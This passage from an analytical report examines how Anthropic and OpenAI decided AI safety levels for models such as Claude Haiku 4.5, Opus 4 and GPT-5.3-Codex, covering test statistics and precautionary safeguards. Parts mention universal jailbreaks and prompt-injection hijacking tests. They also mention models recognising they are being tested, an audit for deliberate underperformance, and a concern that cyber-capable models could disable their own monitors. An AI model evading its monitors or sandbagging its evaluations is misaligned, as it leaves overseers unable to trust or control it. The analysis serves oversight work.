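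Anthropic explained this result by looking at the two parts of the task, designing genetic sequences and writing laboratory protocols. The overall scores are close to the product of the scores for the two parts, as expected if success requires both. On the first task, this product is about 0.77 for Haiku 4.5 (0.87 × 0.88) and about 0.60 for Sonnet 4 (0.70 × 0.86), so Haiku 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 came almost entirely from sequence design. But on the second task, Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.19 for sequence design, compared with Sonnet 4's 0.69. Anthropic concluded that Haiku 4.5 was not reliably good at designing sequences.

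That is a reasonable conclusion about the general skill, but it does not fully support the rule-out. The two tasks concern different biological agents, and an attacker would need only one, so a model that can help with the first is not made safe by failing with the second. Anthropic needed reason to think 76% on the first task overstated the practical help the model could give, and a poor score on a different task is only indirect evidence of that.

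The low score also needed checking. Opus 4.1 had done worse than expected on the second task because Anthropic had not used a helpful-only version. Anthropic did test helpful-only versions of Haiku 4.5, but did not say whether the reported scores came from one of them. If refusals or a technical problem lowered the sequence-design score to 0.19, the main argument for discounting the first task would be much weaker.

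For synthesis screening, Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 already scored at or near the maximum on four of the five criteria, so small gains on those meant little. On the fifth, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50, higher than even Sonnet 4.5's 0.42. Anthropic answered that a model that meets a necessary criterion half the time does not meet it reliably. That supports the rule-out, though an attacker who could recognise a successful design might try again.

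Anthropic also ran its harder biology tests, which are meant to rule out ASL-4, and found that Haiku 4.5 performed clearly below Sonnet 4 on all of them. This is probably the best evidence that the high score on the first virology task did not reflect a broad gain in biology. But Anthropic did not publish the scores, and these tests measure a different ability from the one that would help a beginner follow known methods.

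Outsiders can judge some of these tests better than others. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that question-and-answer benchmarks such as LAB-Bench usually have public examples. Developers reveal too little about their other evaluations, including the long-form virology tasks, for readers to know what a score means. There are good security reasons to keep the virology tasks private, but doing so made the result that most needed explaining one of the hardest for outsiders to interpret.

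In its launch announcement, Anthropic justified ASL-2 by saying that Haiku 4.5 posed only limited risks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the weapons tests it reported for the model were all biological. The company relied on partners to assess the other kinds of weapon, and it had not asked its government partners to test this model before release.

### The testing behind Claude Sonnet 4

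When Anthropic placed Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 in May 2025, its evidence included tests with people.

In a controlled trial, groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 1.70 times. Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable. All the participants made critical mistakes, so none of the plans would have worked as written.

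The small groups make the ratio uncertain. Anthropic reported scores of 25% ± 13% and 42% ± 11%. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the uplift is about 2.3 times, well within the limit. If they are standard errors, the bound is about 4.4 times and the trial could not have ruled out an unacceptable uplift. The first reading is more natural for groups this small. Another weakness is that the trial used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final model. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was also under the limit, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the need for ASL-3.

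Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models. They found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, and clearly below Opus 4. Sonnet 4 had improved in some areas, but they judged the improvements too small to increase the harm it could do.

The automated results were less clear. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two long-form virology tasks, both in the middle zone that calls for more evaluation. In the later comparison with Haiku 4.5, it gave these scores as 60% and 58%, which suggests that scores can vary this much between runs or versions. Sonnet 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's limit of 27. Opus 4 also got 17, so this test did not distinguish Sonnet 4, which Anthropic placed under ASL-2, from Opus 4, which it placed under ASL-3. Graders had to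 mark the answers by hand, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable.

Anthropic could weigh Sonnet 4's middling virology scores against the results of tests with novices and specialists. Haiku 4.5 scored higher than Sonnet 4 on one of the same virology tasks but had not been through such tests. Anthropic used the human tests of Sonnet 4 to interpret Haiku 4.5's higher score.

A few days of expert red-teaming, aimed at the agent in the first virology task, would have addressed this directly and cost far less than a new uplift trial. Government testing would have gone beyond what Sonnet 4 received, since Anthropic's account of the tests by the American and British institutes in May named only Opus 4.

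### Checking the software result

The autonomy result, 36.6%, passes only narrowly with a one-sided 95% bound, because the test has only 45 tasks. The formula for the upper bound gives about 48%, just below 50%. With a two-sided 95% interval, which is stricter about this kind of error, the upper end is about 51%.

An exact calculation puts the result even closer to the cut-off. The one-sided upper bound would be about 49% for 16 passes and about 51% for 17, and Haiku 4.5 averaged 16.45. The result therefore supports the claim that the model was below the cut-off, but leaves almost no margin for error if elicitation was weak.

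These bounds assume that the 45 tasks are like a random sample of all the long software tasks that matter. Anthropic selected them from an existing benchmark by estimated difficulty, and they all came from Python projects. If the benchmark is unrepresentative, the true uncertainty is larger. Sampling error matters here because Anthropic's checkpoint concerned "a wide range" of software work, not only these tasks.

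Another assumption makes the bounds too wide: they count each task as a single pass or failure, while Anthropic's method averages over ten runs. If Haiku 4.5 always passed some tasks and always failed the others, the repeated runs would add no information and the bound would stay at 48%. If it had the same 36.6% chance of passing every task, ten runs would give 450 useful attempts and the bound would fall to about 40%. The correct bound is somewhere between these two figures, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate it without results for each task.

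The comparison with Sonnet 4 is much less precise. The scores, 36.6% and 36.7%, are nearly equal, but if the two sets of tasks were independent, the difference would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

The two sets probably overlap almost completely, since Anthropic used 42 tasks in its earlier tests and 45 later. Comparing the models task by task would then narrow the uncertainty. If the models had different results on a fifth of the 42 shared tasks, and each passed half of those, the difference between their scores would be uncertain by about 14 points either way. If they had different results on only a tenth, it would be uncertain by about 10 points. Depending on how Haiku 4.5 did on the three added tasks, it solved between 32% and 39% of the original 42.

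The cut-off itself is also open to doubt. Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.3% on the same test, below the 50% cut-off, but Anthropic wrote that its models had "arguably" reached the checkpoint anyway. The company was evidently right not to rely on the score alone, but this means a model can score below the cut-off and still have the ability the test was supposed to rule out. Haiku 4.5 scored about 9 points lower than Sonnet 4.5.

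By then it was the only one of the two original tests still used to rule out the checkpoint. In May, Anthropic had also asked models to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file, and had decided to stop using this test as a rule-out if the success rate exceeded 20%. Sonnet 4, the reference model, succeeded in 8 of 29 attempts (27.6%), so Anthropic retired the test.

A mistake about autonomy would have mattered less than one about biology, because Anthropic had set the checkpoint well below the AI R&D-4 threshold. On a set of AI research tasks that the company used to rule out that threshold, Sonnet 4 had scored 0.365, below the cut-off of 0.6.

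### Would it have passed the European comparison?

Anthropic did not justify the decision under the EU's Code of Practice, so applying the Code's conditions to the published scores is a hypothetical exercise.

Sonnet 4 would probably qualify as the reference model. It was on the market before the Commission published the safety chapter, Anthropic knew its own model well, and the company had no evident reason to think the model's risks were unacceptable.

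Haiku 4.5 would have more trouble qualifying as similarly safe for biological risk. On a strict reading, none of its benchmark scores can exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin. It scored 9 points higher on scientific figures, 16 points higher on the first virology task and 10 points higher on one of the synthesis screening criteria. It also failed the same condition for general capabilities if we count Anthropic's claim that it surpassed Sonnet 4 at tasks such as using a computer.

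Anthropic could have replied that the Code allows minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. That argument might work for scientific figures, but it is harder to make for the virology task, where the model rose from low in the middle zone to within 4 points of the level that pointed towards ASL-3. Anthropic could also have argued that the long-form tasks are too elaborate to count as light benchmarks. But the Code separately requires that the provider not know of any capability difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and Anthropic knew about this difference.

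The case is stronger for cyberattacks, because Haiku 4.5 solved seven fewer Cybench challenges than Sonnet 4. The provider would still have to consider Haiku 4.5's lower price and higher speed. Anthropic advertised the model for running many copies in parallel.

Opus 4 would have been a safer reference for capabilities. It scored 0.83 and 0.72 on the two virology tasks, higher than Haiku 4.5 on both. But Opus 4 was under ASL-3, so the comparison would have supported releasing Haiku 4.5 only with equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had relied on Sonnet 4 and the comparison had failed, the Code would normally have required independent evaluators to test Haiku 4.5 for biological risk. The outside test Anthropic reported, by the security company Gray Swan, measured whether attackers could hijack the model with hidden instructions.

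### Reactions and the next Haiku model

The ASL-2 decision seems to have attracted little public comment. On 15 October 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a different part of Anthropic's findings on his blog, about three extreme scenarios built to test whether a model would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic did not publish full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model's responses often included statements that it was probably in a test.

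Evaluation awareness could also have affected the capability scores. Anthropic found clear signs of it in about 9% of the conversations in its main behavioural audit. In a separate audit, Anthropic tested whether the model's effort changed when it was given similar tasks in different settings, sometimes with the added information that the work would help build a safeguard against the model itself. Anthropic found no cause for serious concern. This is some reassurance about the low biology scores, though the audit did not check the biology tests themselves.

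Later decisions have had more outside scrutiny. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* independently assessed whether that model, released in 2026, could replace the rare expertise needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, the threshold that Anthropic now calls CB-2. It agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but criticised Anthropic for relying too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts, which the company did not have for Haiku 4.5.

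Anthropic used light testing again for the model's successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that it ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risk, again because the model was not at the frontier. On four tests of help with known weapons, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Claude Sonnet 5, but lower than Claude Opus 5. This time the company treated the model as having reached the threshold for such help and gave it the matching safeguards, including filters. Anthropic therefore no longer needed the light tests to justify weaker protection against beginners, only to support the claim that the model was below CB-2, a threshold it had already judged several more capable models to be below.

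## Applying stricter safeguards without proof that they are needed

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under its baseline safeguards because it was prepared to argue that the model was below the biological threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold if it could not make that argument. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made important decisions on this basis since May 2025.

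### The default in version 2.2

Under section 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, applying stricter safeguards meant upgrading the model to ASL-3 and confirming in a follow-up assessment that it did not need ASL-4. Anthropic could do this without showing that the model was dangerous.

If a model kept its baseline safeguards until somebody proved it dangerous, a developer would benefit from small tests and poor elicitation, because they prove very little. Under Anthropic's rule, a developer with poor evidence has to spend money and effort on stricter safeguards, which gives it a reason to test well. This incentive works only if the company admits that its evidence is poor, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made that judgement themselves.

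To upgrade a model to stricter safeguards, Anthropic had to write a Safeguards Report showing that its protections would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Among other things, the company had to build several layers of defence, have testers attack them, and show that it could find and fix a breach quickly. The protections also had to work when customers used the model through another company's platform.

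If Anthropic could not do all this at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking answers on a dangerous subject or sending questions about it to a weaker model. If that failed, it had to withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It also had to pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harshest steps, but under these rules an inconclusive assessment could in principle stop a release.

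### Moving the burden of proof up a level

Once Anthropic had applied ASL-3, it no longer had to show that the model was below CBRN-3, only that it was below CBRN-4, the threshold for help to state weapons programmes.

The ASL-3 security measures depended on that second finding. Anthropic excluded targeted attacks by states from their scope because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm. If the follow-up assessment was wrong, the security would also be too weak.

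According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the company added the CBRN-4 threshold on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it needed to show that Claude Opus 4 was below it. Anthropic expected models at that level to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet specified but had promised to specify before training or deploying such a model. It would therefore have had no finished set of safeguards to apply to a model that it could not show to be below CBRN-4.

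The evidence was also weaker at the higher level, ASL-4. Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models listed six kinds of biological test for ASL-3 and three for ASL-4. One of the three consisted of questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4 scored 0.45 ± 0.08 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41 ± 0.10. The test had no clear pass mark, and both models far exceeded the roughly 10% that its designers expected human experts to score. Anthropic treated the similar scores as weak evidence that Opus 4 was not much more capable than its predecessor, but warned that models could cross an important threshold unnoticed through a series of small gains.

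Opus 4 also performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on a set of computational biology tasks, which neither model could complete consistently. Expert red-teamers thought Opus 4 was unlikely to give other experts substantial help in developing new weapons. Anthropic concluded that the model was still far from the ASL-4 threshold, although it described its work on ASL-4 threats as preliminary. The conclusion was reasonable on this evidence, but it relied more on comparison with an older model and on expert opinion than on any test with a fixed cut-off.

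By August, the main question had become whether Anthropic could rule out ASL-4. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.1, the company put the ASL-4 tests first and listed the ASL-3 tests as "additional".

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold but had improved on some weapons-related tasks. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It made this decision before it had finished testing the new model.

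The test results then gave Anthropic a further reason to apply stricter safeguards. In the weapon-planning trial that also tested Sonnet 4, participants using Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13% on average. Their uplift of 2.53 times was within the 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable, and well below the 5 times it considered a significant additional risk. But if the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the uplift is about 3.4 times, so the trial was too small to show that the true uplift was acceptable.

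Other results were mixed. Opus 4's score on one long virology task counted as evidence for ASL-3, while its score on the other only warranted more investigation. Red-teamers reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the process of getting a weapon, and some of Anthropic's outside partners found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before. But Opus 4 beat the experts on one fewer question about biological weapons than Sonnet 3.7 had. It also failed the synthesis screening test, because none of its DNA designs would both assemble correctly and escape detection.

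Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, described the danger as a novice terrorist becoming able to make a far more destructive weapon. Anthropic was not certain that the model made this possible.

The most visible new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly permitted uses. At first they covered only biological weapons. The company aimed them mainly at universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections across a whole subject. Anthropic expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months,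 so it did not try to block every isolated fact. It also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, searched public forums and black markets for them, and reviewed conversations afterwards with slower but more accurate classifiers.

Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to approve any access to the model's weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The weights are very large, so a thief would have to move an unusual amount of data and would be more likely to set off an alarm.

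Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in version 2.2 of its policy, a change it described as minor in its log. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered, while the previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Opus 4 therefore got much stronger protection than earlier models, but against slightly fewer threats than the policy had covered a month before.

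Anthropic presented the classification as provisional. It continued to test the model and reserved the right to return it to ASL-2.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, summer 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision eight weeks later about ChatGPT agent, a system that can research a question on the web, operate a browser and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company would treat the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although there was no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

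Anthropic's policy required this course, whereas OpenAI's left more room for judgement. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff should start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. But the internal committee's listed options do not include treating a model as High because the evidence is inconclusive. The committee can still choose to do so, but it could also have asked for more research and left the model's status open.

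The agent's tools made its test scores hard to interpret. A model that can search the web may look up the answers to a test instead of working them out, in which case its score would overstate its reasoning ability. But an attacker could also search the web, and might find better ways to use the system than OpenAI's testers did, so the scores could understate the risk. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also ran its own biology tests and red-teaming.

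Fortune (2025) reported the same reasoning from OpenAI's staff. Keren Gu, a safety researcher, said the company had activated the safeguards despite lacking definitive evidence, and a colleague said releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included training the model to refuse requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, and systems that flagged suspicious requests for expert review. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, also mentions always-on classifiers and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

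In August, OpenAI gave GPT-5's main reasoning model the same classification for the same reason and in almost the same words. By February 2026, the company was routinely applying it to each new model in the GPT-5 series.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI's first precautionary classification for cyberattacks is the clearest example of a developer losing its grounds for ruling out a threshold. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. It then used one test, with a cut-off, for each skill. A model that failed any of the tests lacked a skill that a severe attack required, so OpenAI had grounds for placing it below the High threshold.

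OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this coding model was the first to pass all three tests. OpenAI considered this "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The hacking challenges follow scripted paths, the consistency test covers only web applications, and the practice networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack. OpenAI could not be certain that the model had reached High, but it could no longer use a failed test to rule that out.

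The new classification does not show that the model was much more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, but it scored 87% on the test OpenAI associates with that skill, and the new model scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be due to chance. The two models also scored the same on the professional hacking challenges. If the consistency test decided the classification, a very small difference in scores moved the model into a category with much stricter safeguards. This is unavoidable with a fixed cut-off when models are close to it, as both of these probably were.

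Fortune (2026) lists the safeguards as safety training, automated monitoring, special access for trusted users, and enforcement against people who misuse the model. OpenAI's framework also requires the company to protect a model at the High level in cybersecurity from theft, and to guard against misalignment when it uses the model internally on a large scale. The misalignment safeguards are required because a model that is good at breaking into computers might be able to disable the systems that monitor it.

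Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, but the system card left open whether the model had reached the threshold.

### When the next level means stopping work

This practice is much more disruptive at the top of a developer's scale. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires adequate safeguards before a High model is released, but it had not specified safeguards for Critical models, and until it did, OpenAI had to halt further development of any model at that level. If OpenAI had applied the precaution it used for GPT-5.3-Codex at the Critical level, it would have had to stop work on its most advanced model because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

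OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. When it could not rule out on 7 August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, it locked the model down but gathered more evidence before deciding whether it met the threshold. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did.

It is reasonable to require more evidence for a classification when a false positive would do more harm. OpenAI did not need that evidence to justify protections it could add at once and remove later, which were worth having from the first day of doubt. The model turned out to be above the Critical threshold, so waiting for proof before adding any protection would have left it under weaker safeguards for three and a half weeks.

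Anthropic has continued to apply stricter safeguards without proof that they are needed, even though its current policy no longer contains the rule in section 3.3. In 2026, it gave Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 strong safeguards against help with known weapons and argued only about whether the models had reached the next threshold. Showing that a model is below the thresholds for AI research has been harder, and stricter safeguards against misuse do less to settle that question.

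### Why developers act before they have proof

The most practical reason to apply stricter safeguards without proof is to save time. Anthropic observed that assessing a model takes longer as it approaches a threshold, because easy tests can no longer show whether the model is below it. A developer that waited for the results of a laboratory trial before every release would release very few models. The developer can hold the model back until testing is finished, release it under the baseline safeguards and hope that it is below the threshold, or release it under strict safeguards and continue testing. The last option gives users the model sooner without assuming that it is below the threshold.

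Acting early also lets a developer find faults in its safeguards before lives depend on them. Anthropic expected its first version of ASL-3 to be imperfect and wanted to "learn, iterate, and debug it". Real users ask questions and real attackers try methods that a filter's designers did not foresee. This argument for acting early is strong if the model turns out to be below the threshold. If the model is already above it, the developer is learning while people are at risk, though they would be at greater risk without any filter.

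The errors also differ in how easily they can be corrected. A developer can relax an unnecessary filter in a day, but the harm from a missed danger may be permanent. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the ChatGPT agent decision on similar grounds and offered it as a model for other developers. It called this kind of precaution "essential" for emerging technologies.

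A developer that applied strict safeguards to every model, however weak, would burden its users and gain almost nothing. Whether to use strict safeguards depends on how likely the model is to be above the threshold and how much harm they would prevent.

### An expected-cost example

Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, *H* the expected harm that the strict safeguards would avert if it is, and *K* their cost. The developer should apply them if

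p × H > K

or equivalently if *p* is greater than *K*/*H*. The formula in the opening section counted the cost only when the safeguards proved unnecessary. Here the developer pays it in either case, which is more realistic and makes little difference when *p* is small.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose strict safeguards for one model cost $50 million a year, including staff, computing and lost customers. If the model is above the threshold and has only baseline safeguards, it adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If strict safeguards would prevent 80% of that harm, *H* is $800 million, and the developer should apply them whenever *p* is greater than 50/800, or 6.25%.

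Two assessors might read the same test results and disagree about whether to apply the safeguards. One who thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is above the threshold would expect the safeguards to avert $160 million of harm and would apply them, while one who puts the chance at 2% would expect them to avert $16 million and would not.

Test scores do not settle the disagreement, because the chance that a model with a given score is above the threshold also depends on what proportion of all models are above it. In the earlier example of a rule-out test, that proportion was a tenth, and a model with a high score had a one-in-three chance of being above the threshold. At that probability, the developer should apply the safeguards. If the proportion were one in a hundred, a model with the same score on the same test would have a 4.3% chance, and the developer should not apply them. Nobody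 has measured the actual proportion, and no large population of similar models exists in which to measure it.

The harm is just as uncertain. The next table changes only the added yearly chance of an attack.

| Added yearly chance of an attack | Harm averted if the model is above the threshold | Apply the safeguards if *p* is greater than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $8 billion | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $800 million | 6.3% |
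| 1 in 10,000 | $80 million | 62.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $8 million | Never worth the cost |

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can quantify this risk from solid real-world statistics. Anthropic also did not know how far the uplift in its planning trial would carry over to a real attempt, or how much a lack of hands-on laboratory skill would hinder an attacker.

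Even the share of harm that the safeguards would prevent is a guess. Anthropic forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would usually be available on no more than one day in five to ten. The filters would then work as intended on at least 80% of days, but that doesn't mean they would prevent 80% of the harm. An attacker who needs help for months would be interrupted repeatedly, while one who could get everything in a single afternoon would only have to wait for a day when a jailbreak was available.

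The act-as-though rule lets a developer decide without putting a number on any of this, but the developer still has to make a judgement. A company that declares a model "sufficiently far below" a threshold has implicitly decided that *p* is small enough to accept.

The example also helps to explain why these classifications soon became routine. Much of the cost comes from building the classifiers and securing the computer systems, both of which the developer can reuse. If $40 million of the $50 million goes on work that also protects the next model, protecting that model costs only $10 million more, and strict safeguards are worth applying whenever *p* is greater than 1.25%. A developer that has already paid for ASL-3 therefore has much less reason to argue about whether a later model needs it.

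### What the safeguards have cost so far

Developers have published few figures on the actual downsides of stricter safeguards. The clearest figures are for false positives, which are harmless requests that filters wrongly block. Anthropic tested how quickly it could repair its classifiers after people found new jailbreaks. It used a language model to generate many variations on the known attacks and retrained the classifiers on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false positive rate on GPQA-bio, a set of graduate-level biology questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

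The repair was probably worth it, since it stopped about 19 in 20 of the attacks that would have succeeded. It is more concerning that the classifiers were already blocking more than one in six graduate-level biology questions before the repair. Very few customers ask such questions, and Anthropic expected false positives to affect only a narrow range of traffic, though it did not say how narrow. The people affected are mostly biologists, so an average over all customers would understate the burden on them.

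When real attacks are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless conversations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, and that a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It would block about 100 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. A developer could still think the filter is worth using, but it should not conclude from a large number of blocks that many people are attempting attacks.

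OpenAI's published refusal rates on biology tests vary widely between models with similar classifications. On questions about the unwritten knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, GPT-5.2-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 0.1% of the time, GPT-5.3-Codex 8.3% and GPT-5.2-Thinking 30%. Refusing such questions may well be right. On OpenAI's other biology tests, which include finding mistakes in ordinary laboratory protocols, the rate was below 4% for every model. These tests do not measure how often models refuse paying customers, but the results suggest that the burden on legitimate users depends heavily on how the developer trains each model.

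OpenAI counts these refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This prevents a model's safeguards from making it look less capable, but sometimes credits the model with knowledge it does not have.

Classifiers also need computing power, because another model has to read every request and answer. Anthropic called the added load "moderate" and gave no figure. It probably matters most for small models. A hypothetical filter costing 50 cents per million tokens would add about 4% to the price of a model sold at $12 per million and 20% to one sold at $2.50. Developers also most often use light tests to assess cheap models, which a precautionary classification would hurt most financially.

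Security takes staff time as well as money. Anthropic assigns employees to it, and the two-person approval rule slows down even researchers who have good reason to work with the weights.

Researchers outside the company may lose access to abilities they need for their work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide to using its coding models, lists defensive work that relies on the same knowledge as attacks, including testing a client's systems for weaknesses and analysing malicious software. To reduce the harm to defenders, OpenAI began a pilot, described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported that the company was also offering $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence.

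Anthropic exempts some organisations from particular filters after checking them by hand. An organisation must already have a relationship with Anthropic and show that it is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the company's usage policy. These are sensible conditions for access to dangerous material, but they favour established institutions. A new laboratory or a scientist working alone may have an equally good reason to ask but no record with Anthropic.

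## How precautionary classification can mislead

A developer can apply strict safeguards without knowing whether a model needs them, but other people will still take the decision as evidence about the model. The decision can mislead both them and the developer about how dangerous the model is and how much of the danger the safeguards remove.

### When safeguards replace measurement

A test is worth most to a developer when the result could change a decision. Once strict safeguards are in place, the only decision a test can change is whether to remove protections the developer has already built. In the earlier cost example, safeguards cost $50 million a year, and one assessor put the chance that the model was above the threshold at 20%. By that estimate, a perfect test would have an 80% chance of letting the developer drop the safeguards, for an average saving of $40 million a year. But if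 the developer has already built most of the system for other models, and protecting this one costs only $10 million more, the average saving falls to $8 million.

Anthropic's system cards show a shift of this kind. Its decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 drew on a trial in which people planned a biological weapon with and without the model. The November system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists no new trial like it. Anthropic still ran four of the automated biology tests it had used for CBRN-3. Its three exercises with people were a virology trial, expert red-teaming, and red-teaming with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, but all three were aimed at ASL-4. Readers therefore cannot tell from the card whether the uplift for novices had grown since Opus 4.

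The card also shows how easily a precautionary classification can be mistaken for a finding that a model is dangerous. Anthropic wrote that it had applied ASL-3 to Opus 4.5 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". Many readers would take this to mean that the model had crossed CBRN-3, but Anthropic's stated conclusions cover only CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4. Anthropic had called the original classification of Opus 4 provisional, but its public log of policy developments has no later entry on whether that model was above the threshold.

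In Anthropic's defence, it kept measuring and moved its most expensive tests to the threshold where a decision was still open, which is a sensible use of scarce experts. The loss falls mainly on others who need to know whether models at this level really help novices, such as a government planning its defences or a company considering releasing the weights of a similar model. Anthropic loses something too, because trials with people are the best check on its quick tests. An occasional trial of a model already under strict safeguards would show whether the company is interpreting high scores on those tests correctly.

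### When the next threshold is vague

Once a developer stops arguing that a model is below one threshold, it must decide whether the model is below the next one, which may be less well defined. Anthropic had committed to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. It dropped that commitment in March 2025, shortly before it first applied ASL-3, arguing that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

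By November, Anthropic was having trouble ruling out either of the two remaining thresholds for Opus 4.5. In the virology trial, experts using the model scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those using earlier models, though their protocols still would not have worked. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CBRN-4, but admitted that the case was less clear than it would have liked. More tests would have solved only part of the problem. CBRN-4 concerned raising a second-tier state weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one, and Anthropic knew little about such programmes, partly because governments restrict the information. It therefore had trouble judging which skills mattered or how much risk a given score implied.

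Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the cut-offs on the benchmarks Anthropic used to rule out AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, so the company turned to other evidence. It surveyed 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the model in Claude Code, its programming tool. None of them believed that the model could fully automate an entry-level, remote-only research or engineering role. Anthropic also judged that the model would struggle to investigate problems and work with colleagues as a junior researcher does, or to stay on course over several weeks.

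The survey is useful evidence because heavy users are more likely than others to have seen what a model can do. But it covered only 18 people. Even if they were a random sample of heavy users, the result would be compatible with up to 15% of such users disagreeing. The respondents also worked for the company whose model they were judging. The question was about full automation, so a unanimous "no" gives little idea of how close the model was to the threshold. Anthropic thought it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, were not very far from it.

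In February 2026, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 4.6 below AI R&D-4, despite misgivings about how subjective that judgement had become. Later evidence shows why staff opinions are a poor substitute for a clear test, because employees' sincere estimates of how much faster they work can give little indication of how much faster the whole company is progressing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on METR's investigation of the company that autumn. Employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but the company's benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

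The benchmark trend is also inconclusive. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and Anthropic's current threshold for AI research requires a doubling, so the data are compatible with progress well below or well above the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the threshold had already been crossed. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

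When Anthropic declared this threshold met eight days later, its policy had no ready-made set of safeguards for it, whereas ASL-3 had provided one for biology. The policy contains plans, such as recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for signs of trouble. It also recommends that the industry adopt roughly the security level that the research institute RAND calls SL4, which is meant to withstand very well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic does not commit to reaching it alone. The company told investors that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

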